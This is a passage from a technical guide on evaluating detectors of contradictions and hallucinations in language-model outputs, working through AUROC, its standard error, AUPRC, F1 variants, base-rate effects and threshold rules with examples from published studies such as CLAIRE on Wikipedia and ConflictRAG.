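If the seven-answer detector reported only its decisions at a threshold of 0.5, its AUROC would be (2/3 + 3/4) / 2, or 0.71 instead of 0.83. Comparing a yes-or-no LLM judge with a graded detector by AUROC can therefore put the judge at a disadvantage. It is fairer to set the graded detector's threshold so that its false positive rate matches the judge's, and then compare their recall.

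### AUROC at or below 0.5

A detector's scores can be informative even when its AUROC is 0.5. If two conflicts score 0.9 and 0.1 and two non-conflicts score 0.5 and 0.4, the first conflict outscores both non-conflicts and the second outscores neither, so the AUROC is 0.5. The detector may still be good at finding one kind of conflict and bad at finding another.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score non-conflicts higher than conflicts. Reversing its scores turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but an evaluator has to choose the direction before seeing the test labels, because a reversal chosen from those labels always looks like an improvement.

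The rule matters for *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest comparisons of detectors. It tested 16 methods on 17 collections covering trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks, with AUROC as the main measure. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the team left out refusals. They used the full test set to fix the direction of each detector's scores, and none of the AUROCs they report is below 0.5. A table made this way could not show results like Cherif's, in which three of six detectors scored correct answers higher than wrong ones. A developer using one of these detectors would still need to know whether a higher score points to a wrong answer or a correct one.

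### How far chance can move the figure

An AUROC computed from a sample of cases would come out differently with another sample. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With A for the AUROC, m for the number of conflicts and n for the number of non-conflicts:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n) }

Q1 is the chance that two randomly drawn conflicts both outscore one non-conflict, and Q2 is the chance that one conflict outscores two non-conflicts. Evaluators can compute both directly from the data or use the approximations Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A). For the 109 brain scans, the standard error was 0.032. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC.

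The smallest model that Hossain and colleagues tested had 32 conflicts among 1,337 test cases and an AUROC of 0.47. These values give a Q1 of 0.307, a Q2 of 0.301 and a standard error of 0.051. The interval is 0.47 ± 0.10, so the data are compatible with a slightly useful detector (0.57) and with one that tends to score conflicts lower than other cases (0.37).

The rarer class limits the precision, even though there are more than 1,300 cases in total. The standard error would still be 0.050 with a million non-conflicts, but it would fall to about 0.026 with 128 conflicts instead of 32.

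Li and colleagues estimated the same uncertainty by bootstrapping: they drew new test sets at random from the existing one and recomputed the AUROC each time. A probe called MIND scored 0.86 on 1,964 trivia answers, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.88. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with only 33 test answers, it scored 0.68, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.87. The paper gives both test sets equal weight in its overall averages.

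Waiting until the results are in to choose which label a high score indicates inflates AUROC more when the test set is small. The published HumanEval figures are consistent with 10 answers with one label and 23 with the other. With that split, an uninformative detector's AUROC has a standard error of 0.11. If the evaluator reverses every result below 0.5, the detector's AUROC will average about 0.59 instead of 0.5.

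These intervals account only for the choice of test cases, not for label errors or the variation from retraining a probe or sampling new answers.

### Equal AUROCs, different detectors

Two invented detectors, X and Y, have the same AUROC. X scores 60% of the conflicts above every non-conflict but cannot distinguish the other 40% from non-conflicts. Y scores 60% of the non-conflicts below every conflict but cannot distinguish the other 40% from conflicts. Each ranks 60% of the conflict/non-conflict pairs correctly and the rest at chance, so its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

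| | Detector X | Detector Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| False positive rate at a recall of 95% | 87.5% | 38% |

Suppose a team checks 10,000 answers, of which 500 are conflicts, and can tolerate 95 false alarms (1% of the non-conflicts). X finds 302 of the conflicts and Y finds 12 or 13. If the team instead has to catch 95% of the conflicts, Y raises fewer than half as many false alarms as X.

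Some researchers deal with this by measuring the area under only part of the curve, for example up to a false positive rate of 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* objects that a partial area loses the simple meaning of the full area. Recall at the highest false positive rate users will accept avoids this problem because it is easy to interpret.

### WikiCollide and CLAIRE

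Contradictions between Wikipedia articles are hard to detect because the contradicting sentence could be on any of millions of pages. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a detector for these contradictions, and WikiCollide, a labelled collection.

CLAIRE is an agent, a language model that chooses its own searches. Given a single fact, it takes up to ten steps and retrieves 15 passages per search. It can also request background on a technical term or help distinguishing people with the same name. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1. In a trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

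To build WikiCollide, the team sampled 10,000 short passages from Wikipedia's "vital articles", about 50,000 pages that volunteers prioritise for improvement. GPT-4o split the passages into 89,300 single facts. Labelling them all would have been expensive and yielded few conflicts, so the team ran a simple filter that searched for passages related to the facts and used GPT-4o mini to give each one a yes-or-no verdict. This left 1,880 suspicious facts. Annotators removed those that misrepresented their source paragraph, leaving 955.

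The team labelled these facts together with 17 crowd workers, all with graduate degrees, who spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. Annotators saw the passages CLAIRE had gathered, along with one argument that the fact was inconsistent and one that it was consistent. For example, one article implies that the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, while another gives a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. The annotators marked this as a conflict. They did not mark a conflict between two articles that write the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al2BeO4 and BeAl2O4, because chemists accept both forms.

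Of the 955 facts, 331 (34.7%) were conflicts, of these types:

| Type of inconsistency | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Numbers differing by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Numbers differing by one unit, often years | 23.0% |
| Direct logical contradiction | 14.8% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Wrong person, place or organisation | 6.0% |
| Contradiction that has to be inferred | 2.7% |
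| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

The "inconsistent" labels are more reliable than the "consistent" ones. Each "inconsistent" label has a contradicting passage to support it, while "consistent" means only that the annotator found no contradiction in the passages CLAIRE's searches had supplied, 21 on average. If the searches missed a contradiction, the annotator probably labelled the fact consistent, and CLAIRE probably gave it a low score for the same reason. Such shared misses would raise CLAIRE's measured AUROC.

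Semnani and colleagues compared CLAIRE with two simpler detectors. Retrieve-and-verify runs one search for 20 passages and asks a language model for a single score. The entailment pipeline, as its name suggests, has the model judge each of the 20 passages separately, and its score is the number of passages that contradict the fact. With GPT-4o as the language model, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Validation set (477 facts) | Test set (478 facts) |
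| --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIRE | 0.809 | 0.751 |
| Retrieve-and-verify | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| Entailment pipeline | 0.784 | 0.722 |

By the Hanley–McNeil formula, CLAIRE's test AUROC has a standard error of 0.023, larger than its lead of 0.021 over retrieve-and-verify. That doesn't settle the comparison, because both detectors scored the same facts. If the test set has easy facts, both AUROCs rise together, so the difference between them is more stable than either figure. Hanley and McNeil's sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows how to allow for this correlation. The correlation would have to be about 0.9 for the lead to reach two standard errors of the difference. The evidence that CLAIRE is the better detector is therefore weak, although it also led on the validation set.

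The paper also has a real example of scores that are almost yes or no. When the team replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini inside CLAIRE, accuracy on the validation set barely changed (76.5% to 76.3%), but AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.681. o3-mini rarely gave scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Its published accuracy and F1 correspond to a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 13%, which give an AUROC of 0.685 under the yes-or-no formula, so the few intermediate scores evidently added nothing. GPT-4o's recall was 86%, with a false positive rate of 27%. Accuracy barely changed because the two versions made almost the same number of errors, 112 and 113, but the kinds of error were very different. GPT-4o missed 19 conflicts and o3-mini missed 67.

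### Whether AUROC depends on the base rate

AUROC is built from rates within each class, so it gives neither class extra weight when one is rare, as *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes. AUROC therefore seems not to depend on the base rate. Replacing each non-conflict in the seven-answer example with a hundred copies confirms this. The detector now ranks 1,000 of the 1,200 pairs correctly, so AUROC is still 0.83, but precision at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 67% to 2%.

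The copies are no easier to rank than the original non-conflicts, but adding easier ones raises AUROC. If we add 40 new non-conflicts, each so obviously harmless that it scores 0.01, the detector ranks all 120 new pairs correctly. AUROC rises to 130/132, or 0.98, though the detector has not changed. Removing easy cases lowers AUROC. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for outdated facts. Its AUROCs were 0.94 to 0.98 on questions about all years, but 0.80 to 0.93 on questions about years after the model's training cutoff, where the year in the question was less of a clue.

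A language model had already flagged every non-conflict in WikiCollide as suspicious, so these facts are far from typical of Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues report that many of CLAIRE's false alarms involved rounded figures, translated titles, facts that were true at different times, and people with the same name. A random sample would contain many more facts that nothing on Wikipedia appears to contradict.

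The team did run CLAIRE on such a sample, 700 facts drawn at random from the whole of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and manual checks confirmed 23 of those as conflicts. The team therefore estimates that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed conflicts among the other 656 facts. The appendix on the procedure explains only the sample size. A standard formula requires at least 664 facts for a margin of five percentage points at 99% confidence. Without labels for the unflagged facts, nobody can calculate recall or AUROC for this sample.

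The false positive rate is easier to estimate, because almost all of the 700 facts must be non-conflicts. With 21 unconfirmed flags, the rate is about 3%. On WikiCollide it was 27% in the validation set and, judging from the published accuracy and F1, about 42% in the test set. At those rates, CLAIRE would have raised roughly 180 to 280 false alarms among the 700 facts. The team may have used a different threshold for the random sample, but the more likely reason for most of the gap is that the filter had removed the easy non-conflicts from WikiCollide.

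AUROC on random facts could therefore be well above 0.75. If recall were still 86%, the yes-or-no formula would give about 0.91 for this one operating point. But the filter also affected which conflicts were included. If 3.3% of the original 89,300 facts were conflicts, there were about 2,900, more than the 1,880 facts the filter kept in total. Even at 1.6% there were about 1,400, and if a third of the 1,880 were conflicts, the filter kept fewer than half. (Vital articles may have fewer contradictions than the rest of Wikipedia, in which case the filter dropped fewer conflicts.) A simple search had failed to find the conflicts that were dropped, and CLAIRE might miss many of them too. The 0.751 AUROC describes how well CLAIRE sorts facts that already look suspicious, and it can't be applied to Wikipedia as a whole.

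The validation and test halves of WikiCollide also differ, with a base rate of 28.3% in one and 41.0% in the other. The paper says that the labels are randomly distributed between the halves, but a random split would almost never produce so large a gap. Chance could explain why CLAIRE's AUROC is 0.058 lower on the test half, but not why its false positive rate rises from 27% to about 42% at the same threshold of 0.5 and with almost the same recall. The non-conflicts in the test half seem to be harder to classify, or the annotators judged them differently.

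### The case for AUPRC and the reply

When conflicts are rare, a detector can have low precision despite a low false positive rate, as the office-holder probe on Mistral-7B did. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason. The usual alternative is AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *VAE-Inf* (2026), citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), makes the common argument that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance because the abundant normal cases may dominate it, whereas AUPRC concentrates on the rare class.

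Evaluators commonly approximate AUPRC by average precision. They go down the ranking, note the precision at each conflict, and take the mean. In the seven-answer example the conflicts are in first, third and fourth place, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.81. An uninformative detector would get about the base rate, here 0.43, so an AUPRC that is far above chance on one collection may be no better than chance on another with more conflicts.

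The two invented detectors have the same AUROC but different AUPRCs. At a base rate of 5%, X has an AUPRC of 0.65 and Y has 0.12. At a base rate of 50%, X has 0.86 and Y has 0.71. X scores higher even when the classes are balanced, so its advantage does not come from class imbalance.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a general version of this point. Set the threshold at the score of each conflict in turn and record the false positive rate. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. For the seven answers they are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 again. AUPRC uses the same rates but first divides each by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold:

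AUPRC = 1 − (share of non-conflicts) × average of (false positive rate / share of cases flagged)

At a high threshold the detector flags few cases, so each false alarm lowers precision more. For example, suppose six cases, ranked from highest score to lowest, are labeled no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, where "yes" marks a conflict. The AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56, and the average precision is 0.59. A developer could correct either of the two places where a non-conflict ranks directly above a conflict.

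| Correction | AUROC | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Swap first and second | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Swap fourth and fifth | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Both corrections raise AUROC equally, but the one at the top raises AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds at any base rate. They conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on whether mistakes at the top of the ranking matter more than mistakes lower down, not on class imbalance. They also reject the complaint that AUROC looks too high on imbalanced data, because a measure used to compare detectors needs to rise with the right improvements, however high its values are. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* takes the same view, explaining that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else.

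Their second objection is that when groups have different base rates, a developer who selects detectors by AUPRC will tend to improve results first for the group where conflicts are more common, because high scores are concentrated there. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, one way of optimising AUPRC made the ranking within the 1% group worse, while optimising AUROC improved both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and the results mixed where base rates were similar, but the effect grew with the difference in base rates. A conflict detector covering several subjects could have the same problem if contradictions are more common in, say, history than in mathematics.

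McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim they dispute, that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only works that do not make the claim. The work cited most often recommends the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but never says that the area under it is the better summary.

They recommend AUROC for comparing detectors when nobody yet knows how people will use them, and AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and no groups need equal treatment. The second case often applies to a detector that sends its highest-scoring answers to a few human reviewers, so the popular advice to use AUPRC can be right for conflict detection even though the usual reason is wrong. They also recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main concern. That advice is less convincing, because X and Y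 have the same AUROC although Y raises far fewer false alarms at 95% recall. AUROC is still a better guide there than AUPRC, which is higher for X.

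## Computing F1 and allowing for how common conflicts are

AUROC covers every threshold a detector could use. F1 describes the decisions at a single threshold, and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall there:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At a threshold of 0.5, the seven-answer example has 2 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the smaller of the two. A detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

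The F1 formula does not include true negatives. The detector correctly passed three of the seven answers, and F1 would still be 0.67 if it had correctly passed 3,000. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists this as a flaw but accepts F1 for people interested in only one class, as many users of a conflict detector are.

An F1 of 0.67 is hard to explain because it is not a percentage of any group of cases. Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, cites a conversion to a share that is easier to explain: F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN). This is the share of cases that were both flagged by the detector and labelled as conflicts, out of all cases that were flagged or labelled. In the example, four cases (A to D) were flagged or labelled and only A and C were both, so the share is 0.5.

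### F1 at different base rates

Precision depends on the base rate, so F1 does too. To see how, write the counts as shares of all cases, with π for the base rate, R for recall and FPR for the false positive rate. True positives make up πR of all cases, false negatives π(1 − R) and false positives (1 − π)FPR. Substituting these gives:

F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)FPR)

For a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the results are:

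| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The 10% row matches a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). The detector's two rates are the same in every row, so a drop in F1 from one collection to another doesn't necessarily mean that the second is harder. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrates this with two toy datasets. The harder one had the higher F1 when it contained a larger share of anomalies.

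Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend plotting F1 against the base rate instead of publishing one value. They also advise against discarding test cases to match the base rate expected in use. Keeping every case gives more precise estimates of recall and the false positive rate, which can then be used to calculate F1 for any base rate.

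That calculation assumes that the detector would flag the extra non-conflicts as often as it flags the existing ones. The previous section added non-conflicts to the seven answers in two ways, and only the first changes F1. Replacing each non-conflict with a hundred copies gives 100 false positives, and F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Adding 40 obviously harmless answers that score 0.01 adds only true negatives, so F1 stays at 0.67 even though the base rate falls from 43% to 6%. AUROC is unchanged by the copies but rises when the harmless answers are added. Sumpter considers it an advantage of F1 that adding easy cases doesn't raise it, and an advantage of AUROC that its meaning is easy to put into words, and proposes a third measure intended to have both advantages.

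The base rate can also change which of two detectors has the higher F1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule.

| Judge | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 63 | 133 | 20 | 784 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| B | 47 | 69 | 36 | 848 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

B has the higher F1 here, but by the formula A would overtake it if violations made up more than about 11.5% of the responses. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − FPR, which does not depend on the base rate. (For a yes-or-no detector it equals AUROC.)

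Their argument is based on the judges' purpose, which is to estimate how often different models misbehave. On average, the difference a judge reports between two models' rates is the true difference multiplied by R − FPR, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1.

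The argument doesn't apply to a detector that sends its flags to a reviewer. Switching from B to A would find 16 more violations and add 64 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is, which neither measure accounts for.

### The flag-everything baseline

A program that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1. The formula then reduces to:

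F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Flagging every case is the right baseline because no other uninformed strategy is expected to beat it. If the base rate is π, flagging a random share q of cases gives a precision of π and a recall of q, so F1 is about 2πq / (π + q), which is highest when q is 1. The baseline F1 is 0.67 at a base rate of 50%, 0.10 at 5% and 0.02 at 1%.

A high F1 can therefore be close to the baseline. ConflictingQA is a collection of controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, with web pages that argue either side. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, 355 of 434 cases are conflicts. Flagging every case as a conflict gives an F1 of 2 × 355 / (355 + 434), or 0.90. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as its language model, the detector scored 0.949, about halfway from the baseline to a perfect score.

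With Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Gemini, F1 was slightly higher, at 0.957, even though the false positive rate rose from 16% to 29%. The collection has only 79 non-conflicts, so the higher rate added just 10 false alarms, while Haiku found 15 more conflicts. If half the cases were conflicts, the same true and false positive rates would give an F1 of 0.89 for Gemini and 0.86 for Haiku.

### Recovering an unstated base rate

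Many papers leave out the base rate but report accuracy, precision (P) and recall, and these three are enough to calculate it. Every wrong decision is either a false negative or a false positive. False negatives make up π(1 − R) of all cases. Each true positive comes with (1 − P)/P false positives on average, so false positives make up πR(1 − P)/P. Together they equal 1 − accuracy, and solving for π gives:

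π = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P)

For Gemini on ConflictingQA, the published accuracy of 0.9171, precision of 0.9623 and recall of 0.9352 imply that 81.7% of the examples are conflicts. The true figure is 81.8%, and rounding explains the difference.

*ConflictRAG* does not state the base rate for its main detection result. Its detector examines five documents per question, which make ten pairs. For each pair, a small classifier reads numerical representations of the two documents, each combined with the question, and decides whether they conflict. The team trained the classifier on pairs from another collection, ConflictQA. When the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, a language model decides instead, which happened for 27% of pairs. The classifier alone was right on 89.2% of pairs and the language model alone on 95.1%. The combination was right on 90.8%, at 38% of the cost of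 using the language model for every pair.

The test collection, NQ-Conflict, has 500 questions. GPT-4o inserted conflicts into the documents for 375 of them, and the other 125 have none. People checked a sample of 100 and found that 91% of the insertions had worked, so label errors may explain some of the detector's apparent mistakes.

The published precision is 92.1%, recall 85.6% and accuracy 90.8%, so:

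π = 0.092 / (0.144 + 0.856 × 0.079 / 0.921) = 0.42

Allowing for rounding, the base rate is between 41.9% and 42.7%. Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.59, well below the detector's 0.887.

The result also shows that the scores describe document pairs rather than questions. Three quarters of the questions contain a conflict, so 42% must be the share of the 5,000 document pairs that conflict. That would be an average of about 5.6 conflicting pairs per question with a conflict. One document that disagrees with the other four creates four conflicting pairs, and a split of two against three creates six. The 42% is therefore plausible only if most of these questions have more than one dissenting document.

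On AmbigQA, the collection of naturally ambiguous questions, F1 was 83.4% without retraining. *ConflictRAG* attributes the fall to subtler conflicts, but a lower base rate would also reduce F1. The paper gives no precision, recall or accuracy for AmbigQA, so readers cannot work out the base rate from the published scores. If recall stayed at 85.6% and the false positive rate stayed at the 5.4% implied by the NQ-Conflict figures, halving the share of conflicting pairs from 42% to about 21% would lower F1 to 83.4%.

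Such a large change seems unlikely. About 68% of AmbigQA questions contain a conflict, compared with 75% in NQ-Conflict. If the share of conflicting pairs fell in proportion, to 38%, F1 would still be 88.1%. Most of the drop in F1 therefore probably comes from the detector making more errors on the new pairs.

The four counts behind a result can't always be reconstructed. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried to do this for 2,456 results, and a third of them came with too little information to check. When there is enough information, inconsistencies in the reported scores can expose a mistake. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) presents tests for whether a set of rounded scores could have come from the experiment described.

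### Conflict, macro, weighted and micro F1

The F1 figures so far treat conflicts as the positive class. Swapping the two classes gives the F1 for non-conflicts, 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, and weighted F1 weights each score by the size of its class. Micro F1 adds up the counts for both classes before applying the formula. Baygin and colleagues note that micro F1 equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label.

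These versions of F1 can differ greatly when conflicts are rare. The probe that Hossain and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B had 16 true positives, 130 false positives, 55 false negatives and 1,136 true negatives. The table compares it with a program that flags nothing and one that flags everything.

| Version of F1 | Probe | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict class | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
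| Non-conflict class | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Macro | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Weighted | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Micro | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A paper could report an F1 of 0.15 or 0.88 for the same decisions, depending on how it computes F1. The probe's weighted and micro F1 are both lower than those of a program that never flags anything. Only the conflict-class F1 clearly shows that the probe finds few conflicts and raises many false alarms.

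Researchers compute "macro F1" in two ways. Some average the F1 of each class, while others average precision and recall across the classes and then take the harmonic mean of those two averages. For this probe the results are 0.54 and 0.55, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

### Counting questions, document pairs or claims

A detector's F1 can depend on what the evaluator counts as a case. Suppose a question has five documents, one of which contradicts the other four, and the detector flags two of the four conflicting pairs and nothing else. If each pair is a case, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If each question is a case, the detector has found the only conflict, so recall and F1 are both 1.

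False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the *ConflictRAG* detector warned a user whenever it flagged any of a question's ten pairs, with a false positive rate of 5.4% per pair and independent errors, it would raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.946¹⁰, or 43%, of conflict-free questions. Errors on pairs that share a document are probably not independent, which would lower this figure. The detector would also catch nearly every question that has a conflict. On NQ-Conflict, where 75% of questions have a conflict, F1 would rise from 0.89 for pairs to about 0.93 for questions. But the F1 from flagging everything would rise much more, from 0.59 to 0.86, so the detector's lead over that baseline would shrink.

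Liu and colleagues use a different unit, a claim together with all its documents. Anyone comparing their F1 with one for document pairs would have to allow for differences in both unit and base rate.

### Matching reported conflicts to labels

When a detector accepts or rejects prepared cases, the evaluator can compare each decision with a label. A system that reports conflicts in its own words is harder to score, because the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether a reported conflict matches a labelled one.

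*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) describes NatConfQA, a set of questions built from fact-checking data on climate and health. It has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. One question asks how much global temperature has risen, and the passages support both 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C. A good response gives both figures and makes clear that they conflict.

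To score a response, a language model lists the pairs of answers that the response presents as conflicting. Conflict precision is the share of these pairs that conflict in the passages. Conflict recall is the share of annotator-labelled conflicts that the response presents. Because precision is checked against the passages, a response is not penalized for finding a real conflict that the annotators missed. This also means precision and recall count different sets of pairs, so they do not share a single count of true positives.

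The team calculated precision, recall and F1 for each question and then averaged each measure. For GPT-4o, average precision was 85.4, average recall was 37.8 and average F1 was 67.2. That F1 is too high to come from the same questions as the other two figures, because an average of separate F1 scores can never exceed the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which here is 52.4. For example, if precision is 1 on two questions and recall is 1 on one and 0 on the other, the F1 scores average 0.5, but the harmonic mean of the averages is 0.67.

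The reported F1 is above this limit for all eight models tested, and the paper does not explain why. A likely reason is that questions were left out of the F1 average when the response mentioned no conflict, because precision is then 0/0 and F1 cannot be calculated from it. This would remove many of the model's worst failures from average F1 while keeping them in average recall. When the prompt told GPT-4o to point out conflicts, its recall rose by 27.6 points but its F1 by only 12.5, while the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall rose by about 21. Scoring F1 as 0 whenever a response misses every labelled conflict would avoid the problem.

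These conflict scores also cover only the 269 questions that contain a conflict, so reporting false conflicts on the other 408 would not lower a model's precision.

*CLASH* (2026), by As Sami, Tang and colleagues, matches conflicts by word overlap. Its system searches workplace policies for contradictory clauses. One test collection has 100 documents from a local government, with 1,755 clauses and so about 1.5 million possible pairs. The team wrote 100 contradicting clauses and inserted them into the documents. A first stage narrowed the possible pairs to 490, and a language model then re-read each one with its surrounding text.

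A reported pair counts as a true positive if both of its clauses match those of a labelled pair, and each labelled pair can match only one reported pair. Two clauses match if the number of words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter clause, is above 0.35. This test is loose enough that "Supervisors approve all vacation leave requests" matches "All leave requests require approval from the director", with a score of 0.5, because they share three of the six words in the shorter clause. Requiring both clauses to match makes accidental matches less likely.

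Another rule affects F1 more. If an unmatched pair contains a clause that overlaps a labelled clause by at least 0.70, the team leaves the pair out instead of counting it as a false positive. They reason that such a pair is an artefact of inserting clauses into real documents. Of the 490 candidates, 92 matched a label, 214 counted as false positives and 184 were left out. The same rule will usually exclude a second report of a contradiction already found, so repeats usually don't lower F1.

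With GPT-5.1 making the final decisions, the counts were 76 true positives, 5 false positives and 24 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.840. The paper does not report how many of the 184 excluded pairs GPT-5.1 also flagged. Counting any flagged pairs as false positives would leave F1 at 0.840 if it flagged none of them and reduce F1 to 0.42 if it flagged all of them. Moving the 0.70 cut-off by 0.05 changed F1 by at most 0.01, but that does not test the effect of dropping the rule.

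The exclusion would be fair if inserted clauses often contradicted real clauses other than the intended one, but the paper's own check suggests otherwise. A panel of four language models examined 184 pairs from this collection, apparently the same ones, and judged that none was a real contradiction. Any that GPT-5.1 flagged would therefore have been false alarms to someone using the system.

The exclusion also affects the baseline. Phi-4, a smaller model, accepted all 306 counted candidates when it saw the clauses without their surrounding text, and its F1 was 0.453. If it also accepted the 184 excluded candidates, counting them would lower its F1 to 0.31.

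The highest F1 that As Sami and colleagues got, 0.921, was on a collection of confidentiality agreements, and their choice of cases helped. They picked the 52 agreements with the most contradictions from a set of 607, which raised the base rate. They also dropped five of the 17 statements they were checking the agreements against, because no agreement contradicted those five, so they could produce no true positives. They could still have produced false positives.

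## Setting the threshold and testing it on unseen data

A detector can't flag anything until somebody chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold past each score in the seven-answer example gives these results:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Recall − false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
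| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the same three answers as at 0.6, so F1 is 0.67 at both. At 0.4 it also catches conflict D, and F1 peaks at 0.86. AUROC is 0.83 in every row, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

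### Rules for choosing a threshold

The default threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the scores are calibrated, meaning they can be read as probabilities, and if a missed conflict is as bad as a false alarm. A case that scores above 0.5 is then more likely to be a conflict than not, so flagging it minimises the number of wrong decisions. Many detector scores aren't probabilities, though. Semantic entropy computed from ten answers, for example, ranges from 0 to about 2.3, and 0.5 has no special meaning on that scale.

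Even when a detector outputs probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 is usually too high for a good F1. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, saw "no apparent reason" to use it for classifiers trained to maximise F1. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures in AI systems on 31 benchmarks. The detector's median F1 was 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.822 when the team chose the threshold on one half of each benchmark, scored the other half, and then swapped the halves.

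A second rule is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation set. This ties the threshold to the base rate of conflicts in that set, so it may be wrong for data where conflicts are rarer or more common.

The third rule maximises recall minus the false positive rate, a difference known as the Youden index. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, describe it as by far the most common rule in studies of depression questionnaires. Both rates are computed within a class, so the chosen threshold doesn't depend on the base rate of the validation set. But the rule implicitly sets how bad a missed conflict is relative to a false alarm. Suppose the scores are calibrated and the base rate is π. Flagging one more case with score s raises recall in proportion to s/π and the false positive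 rate in proportion to (1 − s)/(1 − π). The first is larger whenever s is above π, so the index is highest when the threshold equals the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the rule flags cases with as little as a 5% chance of being conflicts, and at that threshold catching one more conflict means 19 more false alarms on average.

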